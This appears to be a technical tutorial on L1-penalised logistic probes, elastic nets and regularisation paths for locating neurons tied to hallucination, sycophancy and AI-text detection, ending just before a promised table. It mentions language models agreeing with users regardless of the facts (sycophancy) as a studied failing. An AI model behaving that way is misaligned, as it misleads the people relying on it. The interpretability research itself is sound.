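# Sparse logistic probes and stability selection: finding which activation features carry task information

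## What a sparse probe is and what it is asked to show

A sparse logistic probe is a linear classifier that predicts a label from a few of the numbers inside a neural network. Researchers use such probes to look for the parts of a network that carry information about a task, such as whether the answer a language model has just given is false. Training penalizes the total absolute size of the classifier's weights, so most of them end up at exactly zero, and researchers interpret the remaining inputs as the ones that carry the information. Stability selection checks this interpretation by refitting the probe on many random halves of the data and keeping only the inputs that are selected often enough. Working out what the selected inputs are evidence for is much harder than fitting the probe, which is routine.

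### From activations to a table of numbers

A neural network's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes between its input and its output. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector and adds its output back into it. According to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), attention layers move information between token positions, while feed-forward layers, which hold about two thirds of the parameters, process each token separately and do most of the feature extraction.

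A neuron is one hidden unit of a feed-forward layer. Leaving out normalisation and bias terms, Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, write the layer's output as a sum over its neurons:

$$\text{output} = \sum_j z_j \mathbf{w}_j$$

Here $z_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, a number that changes with the input, and $\mathbf{w}_j$ is a vector that stays fixed after training. So each neuron can change the residual stream only along the direction of $\mathbf{w}_j$, and its activation sets the size and sign of the change.

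The literature uses the word "neuron" more loosely than this. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, apply it to any dimension of a network's internal representation. Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, apply it to the 9,216 hidden-state coordinates they take from BERT, an older language model (768 from each of 12 layers). A hidden-state coordinate is one dimension of the residual stream, which all of a layer's neurons write to, rather than one of those neurons. The difference matters for any method that looks for meaning in single coordinates. A feed-forward layer applies its nonlinearity to each neuron separately, and Gurnee and colleagues argue that this makes individual neurons more likely to mean something on their own. The residual stream has no such preferred axes, so they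 see no reason to expect sparsity there. Blicharz and Grunwald answer that earlier work on BERT did find meaningful signal in single coordinates.

Even proper neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so a third kind of input is the latents of a sparse autoencoder. This is a separately trained network that approximates an activation vector $\mathbf{h}$ as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary, $\mathbf{h} \approx \sum_i f_i \mathbf{d}_i$. Each $f_i$ is the value of one latent, and most of them are zero for any given input. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) uses a dictionary of 16,384 latents for one layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The reconstructions have an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with the original activations, so they are not exact.

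For the probe it makes no formal difference which kind of number comes in, and "feature" can stand for any single input coordinate. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) has the same penalised logistic regression running on neurons and on dictionary latents, over 113 classification tasks. A feature can also be a score that researchers compute from an activation. The CETT score, which many of the recent studies use, divides the size of one neuron's contribution by the size of the layer's whole output:

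$$\text{CETT}_j = \frac{\lVert z_j \mathbf{w}_j \rVert}{\lVert \sum_k z_k \mathbf{w}_k \rVert}$$

The score is meant to avoid counting a neuron as important when it fires strongly but barely changes the output. The score is not quite a share, because contributions can cancel each other and the scores in a layer need not add up to one.

To build the dataset, researchers collect labelled texts, run the model on each, record the features, and average them over the tokens of interest. Each text becomes one row in a matrix of $n$ examples by $p$ features, and each row has a label $y$. The matrix can have far more columns than rows. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 3 4B, a fairly small model with 34 layers of 10,240 neurons. That gives 348,160 features for about 2,000 samples from each question set, or about 174 columns per row.

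If the rows of the activation matrix are linearly independent, some choice of weights fits any labelling of them, even a random one. A perfect fit to the training data is therefore not evidence that the features carry task information. Anything researchers learn from the probe has to come from the penalty and from held-out examples.

### The probe itself

A logistic probe computes a weighted sum of the features and squeezes it into a probability:

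$$P(y=1 \mid \mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\sum_j w_j x_j)}}$$

Training looks for the weights $w_j$ and the intercept $b$ that make the known labels most probable, minus a charge for large weights. With an L1 penalty the quantity to minimise is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big] + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{p} |w_j|$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the probe gives to label 1 for example $i$. The L1 penalty, a cost proportional to the sum of absolute weights, sets many weights to exactly zero. An L2 penalty, proportional to the sum of squared weights, shrinks weights but leaves them non-zero. The elastic net mixes the two. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts against fit. Much software asks for its inverse, $C = 1/\lambda$, so a small $C$ means a strong penalty and few features. The features with non-zero weight after one fit are the selected set.

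The usual measure of a probe's performance is its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. Cavus and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.811 for a probe on nine neurons on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Given a random question the model got wrong and a random question it got right, the probe scores the first higher about 81% of the time. Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not depend on the threshold for classifying an example as positive.

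### Four claims that need different evidence

Having found a selected set, researchers use it to support claims of quite different strength:

1. The activations predict the label.
2. A few features are enough to predict it.
3. These features, and no others, carry the information.
4. The model itself uses these features.

A probe's score on held-out examples is evidence of prediction if it beats a sensible baseline. But a flexible enough probe can learn a task from its labels even if the network has no useful representation of it. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020) guards against this by also training the probe on a control task, in which every word type has a random label. Only the margin between the real task and the random one is evidence that the network represents the task.

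To show that a few features are enough, one retrains the probe on those features alone and compares its accuracy with that of the full probe. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017) provides a clear example. A classifier that used all 4,096 units of a recurrent language model judged the sentiment of film reviews with 92.88% accuracy, and a simple threshold on one of those units reached 92.30%.

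A good score for the selected features doesn't establish that the information is located in them, because it doesn't measure how well other sets would do. Testing that localisation claim requires comparing the selected set with alternatives: random sets of the same size, features that correlate strongly with the chosen ones, and the sets selected when the data change a little. Derogar Odolou and colleagues made the first comparison for hallucination, meaning fluent answers that are factually wrong. Randomly drawn neurons were competitive with the selected ones once the sets were large, so although a small part of the network was enough, it didn't much matter which part. Selection helped mainly when the probe could use very few neurons.

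Whether the model uses the features is a causal question, so answering it requires changing the features while the model runs and measuring the effect on the model's own output. Tiwari and colleagues removed latents that weighed heavily in a truth probe but had little influence on the model's answer, as measured by gradients. The model's True/False answer flipped on 6% of statements. Removing the same number of latents that ranked high on both measures flipped it on up to 27%. Removing the probe-only latents did shift the probe's output, so a study that measures an intervention only through a probe can easily mistake a change in the probe's output for a change in the model's answer.

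The four claims do not form a strict hierarchy, since use and localisation can each hold without the other. Cavus and colleagues found neurons that predicted hallucination, and suppressing them had a small but statistically significant effect on accuracy. This supports the claim about use but not the one about localisation, because most of these neurons had close substitutes elsewhere in the model. Conversely, a single neuron could be the only carrier of information that the model never acts on.

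### How the method developed

The 2017 sentiment result came from a fit with an L1 penalty. The penalty helped when labelled reviews were scarce, and the researchers took this as a sign that few of the units were relevant. A year later, Dalvi and colleagues turned the idea into a general procedure. They trained logistic classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties of words from the hidden states of translation and language models, then ranked the coordinates by absolute weight. They chose the elastic net because an L1 penalty alone tends to keep only one feature from a correlated group, and they expected groups of features to encode some properties. To test a ranking, they kept only its top or bottom coordinates, set the rest to zero, and compared the classifier's accuracy. They also zeroed coordinates inside the translation model and measured how far translation quality fell,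 which tested whether the model used those coordinates.

Durrani and colleagues extended this to BERT and three other pre-trained models in 2020, and automated the choice of penalties. For BERT, a probe using 400 of 9,984 coordinates (4%) tagged parts of speech with 95.86% accuracy, against 96.04% with all of them. A harder syntactic task needed 1,500 coordinates. Their ablations showed that BERT's coordinate ranking mattered much more for parts of speech than for the syntactic task. When they kept 20% of the coordinates and zeroed the others without retraining, the top-ranked ones gave 90.16% accuracy on parts of speech, and random ones gave 28.45%. On the syntactic task, the top-ranked ones gave 75.13% and random ones 71.11%.

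Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2022) survey this work in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* and sort earlier probes by penalty. Probes with an L1 penalty find a few specialised neurons, those with an L2 penalty find groups of neurons that work together, and those with the elastic net find both. They also point out that such methods find neurons that have learned a concept, but do not by themselves show that those neurons matter to the model's performance.

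In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues enforced sparsity more directly by capping the number of neurons a probe may use at $k$. With $k = 1$, they looked for single neurons that track a property of the text. They did this one layer at a time, for over 100 properties, in seven models of up to 6.9 billion parameters.

The current wave began when Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, put all of a model's feed-forward neurons into one L1-penalised fit. They asked the model each TriviaQA question ten times and kept 1,000 questions it always got right and 1,000 it always got wrong, so that the labels would not depend on a single sample. Then they computed CETT scores separately for the tokens that state the answer and for all the others, and counted only the answer tokens of false responses as positive examples. This was meant to keep the probe from picking neurons that are active whenever the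 model states a fact or writes anything. The fit linked fewer than 0.1% of neurons to hallucination.

Others soon adopted the approach. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, repeated the fit in six subject areas and five models. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, studied invented references by applying an elastic net and stability selection to 1.77 million neuron scores from a single model. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, used an L1 selector to study two other failings, repetitive text and sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts), across 23 models.

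The number of training examples per feature has fallen a lot over the course of this work. Dalvi and colleagues trained their classifiers on 20,000 sentences, with every word a labelled example, and the networks they studied had 500-dimensional states, so they had far more examples than features. Blicharz and Grunwald had close to equal numbers, with 7,500 texts per text generator and 9,216 features. In the fits on whole models, features outnumber examples by at least a hundred to one. Many different sets of weights then fit the training labels equally well, so which neurons the probe selects depends largely on the penalty.

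## How an L1 penalty removes features

If a logistic probe separates the two classes perfectly, doubling every weight always lowers its training loss, because the predictions become more confident. Koh, Kim and Boyd (2007), in *An Interior-Point Method for Large-Scale ℓ1-Regularized Logistic Regression*, note that the loss then approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit. A penalty on large weights gives the problem a finite solution. With an L1 penalty, one inequality determines which weights in that solution are exactly zero, and for the first feature it is simple enough to work out by hand.

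### The objective in two forms

Write $\ell_i = -[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)]$ for the loss on example $i$. Koh and colleagues minimise the average loss plus a penalty:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{p} |w_j|$$

Users of scikit-learn, a Python library popular for fitting probes, more often meet a second form, in which $C$ multiplies the summed loss:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{p} |w_j| + C\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i$$

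*CrisisFake* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-written posts about disasters, writes out this form with an L2 penalty in place of the L1 term. Dividing the whole expression by $nC$ doesn't change which weights minimise it. The result is the average loss plus $\frac{1}{nC}\sum_j |w_j|$, so the two forms agree when

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{nC}$$

The documentation page scikit-learn's *Linear Models* prints the divided version, with the sum of the example weights in place of $n$.

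Because of the $n$ in this formula, the same $C$ is a weaker penalty on a larger dataset. A table in the BERT study by Blicharz and Grunwald shows that, with $C$ fixed at 0.005, their probe for text written by GPT-4 selected no neurons from 500 texts and an average of 80 from 7,500. When $C$ was inversely proportional to the number of texts, the average count barely changed. It was 29 for 500 texts at $C = 0.02$, 1,000 at 0.01 and 2,000 at 0.005.

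Published values of $\lambda$ also depend on how each paper writes its loss and penalty. Gao and colleagues sum the loss instead of averaging it, so their $\lambda$ is $1/C$, which is $n$ times the average-loss value. Blicharz and Grunwald write the penalty as $\frac{1}{2C}\sum_j|w_j|$, although scikit-learn's documentation puts the factor of one half only on the squared weights of an L2 penalty. From here on, $\lambda$ is the average-loss value.

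### When a weight stays at zero

The residual of example $i$ is $y_i - p_i$, the label minus the predicted probability. It is positive where the probe underestimates the chance of label 1 and negative where it overestimates it. For each feature, take the average product with the residual:

$$c_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_{ij}\,(y_i - p_i)$$

If $c_j$ is large and positive, the feature tends to be high where the probe's predictions are too low, so a positive weight on it would improve the fit. Specifically, the slope of the average loss with respect to $w_j$ is $-c_j$.

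Now suppose that $w_j$ is zero and consider moving it by a small amount $\varepsilon$. In the better of the two directions, the average loss falls by about $|c_j|\,|\varepsilon|$. The penalty rises by $\lambda|\varepsilon|$ whichever direction one picks. The move lowers the total only if $|c_j|$ is greater than $\lambda$, so at the solution

$$|c_j| \le \lambda \ \text{ if } w_j = 0, \qquad c_j = \lambda\,\text{sign}(w_j) \ \text{ if } w_j \neq 0$$

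Koh and colleagues derive these conditions and show that, together with a matching condition for the intercept, they are necessary and sufficient for a solution. They are sufficient because the objective is convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum.

The second condition means that every feature that survives has the same average product with the residual, $\lambda$ in absolute value, whether its weight is large or tiny. Fitting a feature reduces its association with the residual until only $\lambda$ is left. At that point, a slight further increase in the size of the weight would raise the penalty by as much as it lowers the loss.

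Whether a solver returns exact zeros depends on its algorithm. The liblinear solver, which Blicharz and Grunwald use, updates one weight at a time and can set it to exactly zero. Koh and colleagues use an interior-point method, which approaches the solution gradually and returns very small numbers instead of exact zeros, so they count a weight as zero when $|c_j|$ is at most $0.9999\lambda$.

### The first feature to enter

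With a strong enough penalty every weight is zero, and the probe predicts the same probability for every example. If the classes are balanced and the software leaves the intercept free, that probability is one half. The residual is then $+\frac12$ for every positive example and $-\frac12$ for every negative one. Each class contributes $n/2$ examples, so

$$c_j = \frac{1}{n}\left(\frac12\cdot\frac{n}{2}\,\bar{x}_j^{+} - \frac12\cdot\frac{n}{2}\,\bar{x}_j^{-}\right) = \frac{\bar{x}_j^{+} - \bar{x}_j^{-}}{4}$$

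where $\bar{x}_j^{+}$ and $\bar{x}_j^{-}$ are the feature's averages in the two classes. At zero weights, then, the whole condition reduces to a quarter of the gap between class means.

As $\lambda$ decreases from a large value, the first feature to get a non-zero weight is the one with the largest gap. It enters when $\lambda$ falls below a quarter of that gap. If the features are standardised to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the training set, and the largest gap is 1.2 standard deviations, the first feature enters at $\lambda = 0.30$. For 2,000 examples, this corresponds to a $C$ of about 0.0017. A feature with a gap of 0.8 would enter at $\lambda = 0.20$ if it were the only feature.

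Koh and colleagues use $\lambda_{\max}$ for the value of $\lambda$ at which the first feature enters, and one can compute it from the class means before fitting a model. The scikit-learn function `l1_min_c` returns the corresponding lower limit for $C$. When classes are balanced, the gap between a standardised feature's class means can't exceed 2, the value it reaches when the feature is constant within each class, so no feature can enter at $\lambda = 0.5$ or above. This explains part of Blicharz and Grunwald's table, in which their GPT-4 probe selected no neurons in any setting where the number of texts times $C$ was 2 or less, and $\lambda$ was therefore at least 0.5.

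With unbalanced classes, the factor of one quarter becomes $\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the share of positive examples. In the training data of Gao and colleagues, only one row in four is positive. If all rows have equal weight, their factor is 3/16, and a feature with a gap of 1.2 standard deviations would enter at 0.225 instead of 0.30. Weighting the examples so that both classes count equally brings the factor back to one quarter.

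Once a feature has entered, the probe predicts some labels better than chance, so the residuals shrink and each remaining feature has to be associated with what is left of them. In their main setting, Blicharz and Grunwald trained on 6,000 texts per fit with $C = 0.005$, which makes $\lambda$ about 0.033, so a neuron on its own would need a gap of only 0.13 standard deviations to enter. For four of their six text generators, between 238 and 784 neurons separated human from AI text with a single-neuron AUROC of at least 0.7 (or at most 0.3, which is equally informative). For a neuron with bell-shaped activations, this means a gap of roughly 0.7 standard deviations, about five times what it would need on its own. Yet the L1 probe selected only 58 to 74 neurons for these generators.

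A weight of zero means that a feature adds too little to the other features in the probe to offset the penalty on its weight. The feature may still carry information about the label. When several features carry the same information, the choice among them can be close to arbitrary.

### Why an L2 penalty leaves no zeros

A feature with only two values makes the difference between the penalties easy to see. Let the feature be $+1$ or $-1$, and let it match the label in 80% of the examples of each class ($+1$ for positive examples, $-1$ for negative ones). It has mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a gap of 1.2. If it is the only feature, its average product with the residual works out to $0.8 - \sigma(w)$, where $\sigma(w) = 1/(1+e^{-w})$ is the probability the probe gives to label 1 when the feature is $+1$. Under the L1 penalty the optimality condition becomes

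$$\sigma(w) = 0.8 - \lambda$$

as long as $\lambda$ is below 0.3, and $w = 0$ after that.

An L2 penalty of $\lambda w^2$ adds $2\lambda w$ to the slope, so the condition is $0.8 - \sigma(w) = 2\lambda w$ instead. At $w = 0$ the right-hand side is 0 and the left-hand side is 0.3, so zero can't be the solution for any value of $\lambda$. A small step away from zero barely increases a squared penalty, whereas an absolute penalty grows at the same rate at every distance from zero. An L2 weight is exactly zero only if the feature has no association with the residual, which almost never happens with real activations.

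| $\lambda$ | L1 weight | L1 probability for label 1 when the feature is $+1$ | L2 weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

A given $\lambda$ is not equally strict in the two weight columns, because it multiplies $|w|$ in one and $w^2$ in the other. The important rows are at the bottom of the table, where the L2 weight keeps shrinking without reaching zero.

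### Shrunken weights and refitting

The L1 penalty also makes the probe understate the effect of a feature it keeps. In the table, the probe at $\lambda = 0.1$ keeps the right feature but gives a probability of 70% in cases where the true frequency is 80%.

The penalty understates the weights of weak features by a larger proportion. In linear regression with uncorrelated standardised features, it moves each weight towards zero by exactly $\lambda$ and sets weights of magnitude $\lambda$ or less to zero, which is called soft thresholding. With $\lambda = 0.3$, unpenalised weights of 1.0 and 0.5 become 0.7 and 0.2, so the ratio between them rises from 2 to 3.5. Logistic regression has no such closed formula, but the effect goes in the same direction, so ranking features by the size of their L1 weights makes the leading ones look more dominant than they are.

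Researchers often use the L1 fit only to choose features and then fit a second probe without the L1 term. Gurnee and colleagues retrain a logistic regression on the $k$ selected neurons, regardless of the selection method. Durrani and colleagues retrain on the top-ranked coordinates, adding 1% of the network at a time until accuracy comes close to that of the full probe. Blicharz and Grunwald select features with an L1 probe and measure accuracy with separate L2 probes. It is sensible to keep a mild L2 penalty in the second fit, because even a few dozen selected features may separate a small training set perfectly, and the weights would then grow without limit.

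Refitting corrects the shrinkage but not the bias from selection. The features were selected because they fit the training labels, including chance patterns, so the refitted probe will still look better on those examples than it would on new ones.

Gao and colleagues skip the second fit and interpret the L1 weights directly. They classify neurons with positive weights, whose larger contributions are associated with false answers, as hallucination neurons and exclude those with negative weights. However, the sign of a weight in a joint fit gives the direction of a neuron's association with the label when the other selected neurons are in the probe, which can differ from the direction of its association on its own.

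### The elastic net

In scikit-learn's version of the elastic net, with a mixing number $\rho$ between 0 and 1, the objective is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i + \lambda\left(\rho\sum_{j=1}^{p}|w_j| + \frac{1-\rho}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{p} w_j^2\right)$$

Setting $\rho = 1$ gives the pure L1 penalty, and setting $\rho = 0$ gives the pure L2 penalty. Durrani and colleagues write the same penalty as $\lambda_1\sum_j|w_j| + \lambda_2\sum_j w_j^2$, add it to a summed loss, and search over $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ separately.

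The squared term has no slope at zero, so only the L1 part of the penalty affects whether a weight stays at zero. The condition for staying there becomes $|c_j| \le \lambda\rho$. An elastic net with $\rho = 0.5$ therefore has half the threshold of a pure L1 penalty with the same $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.3$, the two-valued feature from the table has a weight of zero under L1 and 0.38 under this elastic net.

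Lowering $\lambda$ under a pure L1 penalty would also let more features in. The reason to add the squared term is that it makes the penalty smaller when weight is spread over several similar features than when it is all on one. Durrani and colleagues report that with some settings, such as a high L1 penalty, the classifier selected a few very focused neurons and performed very badly on the task.

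### The scale of the features

The threshold $\lambda$ is the same for every feature, but $c_j$ depends on the feature's units. Multiplying all values of a feature by 10 makes $c_j$ ten times larger, although the feature contains the same information. The probe then needs a tenth of the weight to get the same effect, so it incurs a tenth of the penalty. Without standardisation, an L1 probe therefore favours features with large numerical values.

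Blicharz and Grunwald avoid this by standardising every coordinate, using means and standard deviations from the training data only. The studies that use CETT scores (the size of one neuron's contribution relative to its layer's output) mostly seem to skip this step. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Cavus and colleagues describe it. CETT scores are small because a layer has thousands of neurons, and Gao and colleagues call the contribution of any single one "typically infinitesimal" next to the whole.

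Without standardisation, an L1 penalty can admit a weaker feature before a stronger one because the weaker feature's scores have a larger scale. In a made-up example, neuron A's mean CETT score differs between classes by 0.004, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Neuron B's differs by 0.001, with a standard deviation of 0.0008. B separates the classes far better, by 1.25 standard deviations against A's 0.2. But on raw scores A enters first, at $\lambda = 0.001$, and B would need $\lambda$ to fall to 0.00025. After standardisation B enters first, at 0.31, and A would need 0.05.

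Scale also explains why values of $C$ from different studies are not comparable. Cavus and colleagues fitted their probes with $C = 1$. Assuming about 2,000 training rows, this gives $\lambda = 0.0005$, which looks about 67 times weaker than the penalty in the BERT study. Yet their fits kept between 2 and 10 neurons out of 348,160, whereas the BERT fits kept dozens out of 9,216. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the studies also differ in model and task. But with balanced classes, the first neuron to enter at $\lambda = 0.0005$ needs a raw gap of at least 0.002, which is large for a score whose typical value is tiny.

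CETT scores can reasonably be left unstandardised. They already put neurons on a common scale, as rough shares of a layer's output, and someone looking for neurons that matter to the output may want large contributions to count for more. Standardising would put a nearly silent neuron on a par with one that dominates its layer. That is also defensible, but it favours neurons whose contribution changes reliably between the classes, whereas raw scores favour those whose contribution changes a lot in absolute terms. A study that finds "the neurons that predict hallucination" on raw scores may have missed neurons whose contributions are small but change very reliably.

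CETT scores are not always on a common scale across layers. Vaddi and Vaddi define the score as a neuron's activation times the length of its output vector, without dividing by the layer's output. Under this definition, neurons in layers with large outputs will tend to have larger scores, and so a lighter effective penalty, than neurons elsewhere.

Some researchers choose whether to standardise features by comparing accuracy. *CrisisFake* tried 312 configurations of its L2 probe, half of them with standardisation, and the best one on its selection data did not use it. This is a reasonable way to choose for a probe used only for prediction. In an L1 probe, standardisation also changes which features survive, so held-out accuracy alone is a poor basis for the choice.

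### What happens to the intercept

The intercept $b$ sets the probe's baseline probability and isn't tied to any feature, so Koh and colleagues leave it out of the penalty. The liblinear solver does penalize it. According to scikit-learn's reference page for *sklearn.linear_model.LogisticRegression*, liblinear adds an artificial feature with a constant value, 1 by default, and uses its weight as the intercept. The penalty applies to that weight too, which scikit-learn's comparison of solvers lists under "Penalize the intercept (bad)".

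Penalising the intercept does no harm while all other weights are zero if the classes are balanced and the features are standardised, because the best intercept is zero anyway. If only a quarter of the examples are positive, an unpenalised intercept would give every example a probability of 0.25 at that stage, while a penalised one would give $0.25 + \lambda$. For $\lambda = 0.05$, the baseline is 0.30 and the residuals average $-0.05$ instead of zero.

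That leftover can cause the probe to select a useless feature. Suppose a feature has the same mean $m$ in both classes and so doesn't help the probe tell them apart. Its average product with the residual is $-0.05\,m$, which exceeds the threshold of 0.05 in size whenever $|m| > 1$. The feature then gets a non-zero weight because it can stand in for the intercept with a smaller penalty. Anyone who reads the selected set as a list of informative neurons would mistake it for one.

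Centring the features, which is part of standardisation, makes $m$ zero and so removes the problem at this first step. Raw CETT scores are also fairly safe because they are usually far below 1, but raw activations with large averages are riskier. A user of liblinear can reduce the risk by raising `intercept_scaling`, which makes the artificial feature larger and so reduces the penalty on the intercept, or can switch to the saga solver, which doesn't penalise the intercept. Saga is also the only scikit-learn solver for an elastic net, although the documentation doesn't list it as robust to unscaled data.

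### Other ways to choose a few features

An L1 penalty controls the number of features only indirectly. If one wants the best $k$ features for a given $k$, the direct approach is to try every subset, but there are about $3\times10^{19}$ ways to choose 8 neurons out of 1,024. In 2023 Gurnee and colleagues compared several shortcuts on the Pythia models, a family of language models that is small by current standards:

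- The mean difference ranks neurons by the gap between their class means.
- The F-statistic also compares the class means, but relative to the spread within each class.
- Mutual information measures how much knowing one neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the label, and it can detect relationships that aren't linear.
- The L1 method fits one penalised probe and ranks neurons by the absolute size of their weights.
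- Adaptive thresholding fits a series of elastic-net probes, each time keeping only the neurons with the largest weights.
- Optimal sparse probing searches for the provably best $k$ neurons for a closely related classifier, a support vector machine.

They retrained a probe on the chosen neurons in each case and measured its F1 score on held-out data. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged examples that are positive) and recall (the share of positive examples that the probe flags). The scores below are averages over models and tasks, using the best layer for each. The comparison does not include adaptive thresholding.

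| Method | F1, $k=1$ | F1, $k=3$ | F1, $k=5$ | F1, $k=8$ | Run time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.663 | 0.712 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.863 | 0.876 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Logistic regression with L1 | 0.818 | 0.871 | 0.890 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
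| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.876 | 0.891 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The L1 method is the worst of the deliberate methods at $k = 1$ and the best at $k = 8$, and the entry condition suggests why. With both classes weighted equally and a penalty just below $\lambda_{\max}$, an L1 probe would select only the neuron with the largest mean difference. The researchers instead took the neuron with the largest weight in a fit that included many neurons, and that neuron isn't necessarily the best one alone. Fitting neurons jointly helps when selecting more of them, because the fit accounts for what the other neurons already explain. Ranking by mean difference evaluates each neuron separately, so it can fill all eight places with neurons that carry much the same information.

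Two details of the set-up limit what we can conclude from the table. To save time, Gurnee and colleagues first discarded all but the 1,024 neurons with the largest mean difference in each layer, so the L1 method could not select a discarded neuron that was weak alone but useful in combination. They limited the exact search to the top 50 neurons and one minute per problem, and it often ran out of time, which is presumably why it came second at $k = 8$ despite its guarantee of optimality. They recommend the mean difference when speed matters most, adaptive thresholding for trying many values of $k$, and the exact search when a formal guarantee is needed.

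Two selection methods can reach similar scores with different neurons. Blicharz and Grunwald compared their L1 selection with a ranking by single-neuron AUROC and found little overlap, with a Jaccard similarity (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set) between 0.05 and 0.19. They prefer the L1 sets because these were 4 to 13 times smaller for four of the six text generators. For GPT-2 the two sets were about equal in size, and for the Cohere model the AUROC set was smaller, with 38 neurons against 72.

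Their test of which set is more informative is hard to interpret. They describe it as keeping the selected neurons and replacing every other neuron with its average, so a small loss of accuracy would suggest that the set is informative. But they report the results as the loss from ablating the selected neurons, in which case a small loss would mean that the probe doesn't depend much on them.

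## How penalty strength changes what counts as important

An L1 probe selects different features at different penalty strengths, and the smaller sets are not always contained in the larger ones. A feature can be the first to enter the probe and still drop out when the penalty gets weaker. So if a study reports that certain neurons are important for a task, the finding holds for one penalty strength, one sample size and one scaling of the features.

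### The regularisation path

The regularisation path is the whole family of solutions as $\lambda$ falls from $\lambda_{\max}$, where the first feature enters, towards zero. In a well-known example, *Least Angle Regression* (Efron, Hastie and colleagues, 2004) used the lasso, which is linear regression with an L1 penalty, to predict disease progression over a year from ten measurements of 442 diabetes patients. As the penalty weakened, body mass index entered first, then a blood serum measurement, then blood pressure, then another serum measurement. Age came last. At one point on the path exactly four variables had non-zero weights, and a slightly weaker penalty would have given five. Efron and colleagues remark that statisticians could report the four variables as the important ones if the model predicted well enough.

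A feature enters when the absolute value of $c_j$, its average product with the residual, reaches $\lambda$, and leaves when its weight shrinks back to zero. *Piecewise linear regularized solution paths* (2007) describes an algorithm that follows the path from one of these events to the next. Because features can leave, the lasso path can take more steps than there are features, as *Forward stagewise regression and the monotone lasso* (2007) points out. Lasso weights change linearly with $\lambda$ between events, but a logistic probe's weights follow curves, so Park and Hastie (2007) trace its path by repeatedly predicting the next solution and correcting it.

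A small made-up example shows why a feature would leave. It uses linear regression because the arithmetic is easier, and the entry condition is the same as for a logistic probe if the loss is half the average squared error. Suppose neurons Q and R are uncorrelated, and a mixed neuron M has a correlation of 0.6 with each. All three are standardised, and the outcome is exactly $Q + R - 0.1M$. On its own, M has the strongest association with the outcome (1.1, against 0.94 each for Q and R) because it partly stands in for both.

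| $\lambda$ | Weight of Q | Weight of R | Weight of M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.10 |

At $\lambda = 0.9$ the probe selects only M, and at $\lambda = 0.05$ it selects Q and R but not M. When the penalty is strong, one broad feature like M improves the fit with less total weight than two narrow ones like Q and R. Once Q and R have substantial weights, they predict the outcome better than M does, and M becomes redundant. M then returns at about $\lambda = 0.013$ with a negative weight. Depending on the penalty, a researcher who interprets signs could conclude from the same data that M promotes the outcome, is unrelated to it, or counts against it.

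### A grid of strengths and sample sizes

In their September 2026 BERT study, Blicharz and Grunwald vary the penalty and the number of examples separately. They leave BERT's weights unchanged. For each text, they record the vector at the marker token that BERT puts in front of it, after each of the 12 layers, which yields the 9,216 coordinates. The texts come from RAID, a benchmark of human and machine writing. For each of six text generators (GPT-4, GPT-2, MPT, Mistral, LLaMA and Cohere), they take 3,750 human and 3,750 AI texts, spread over abstracts, books, news, Reddit posts, reviews and Wikipedia. The generators produced the AI texts from these human texts, so a probe can't do well just by recognising the topic.

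The main experiment splits the data into five parts and trains on four at a time, with three random seeds, which makes 15 fits per generator. In each fit, an L1 probe with $C = 0.005$ selects coordinates, and a separate L2 probe, trained on all 9,216 coordinates, measures how well BERT's activations predict the label. The L2 probe's average accuracy ranges from 90.5% for Cohere to 98.8% for GPT-4. Because the L2 probe is separate, its accuracy doesn't depend on which coordinates the L1 probe selects.

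Before the main experiment, they ran the L1 selector at six values of $C$ and six sample sizes, with 15 random draws for each combination. The table shows the average number of selected coordinates for GPT-4, with the average Jaccard similarity between pairs of draws in brackets.

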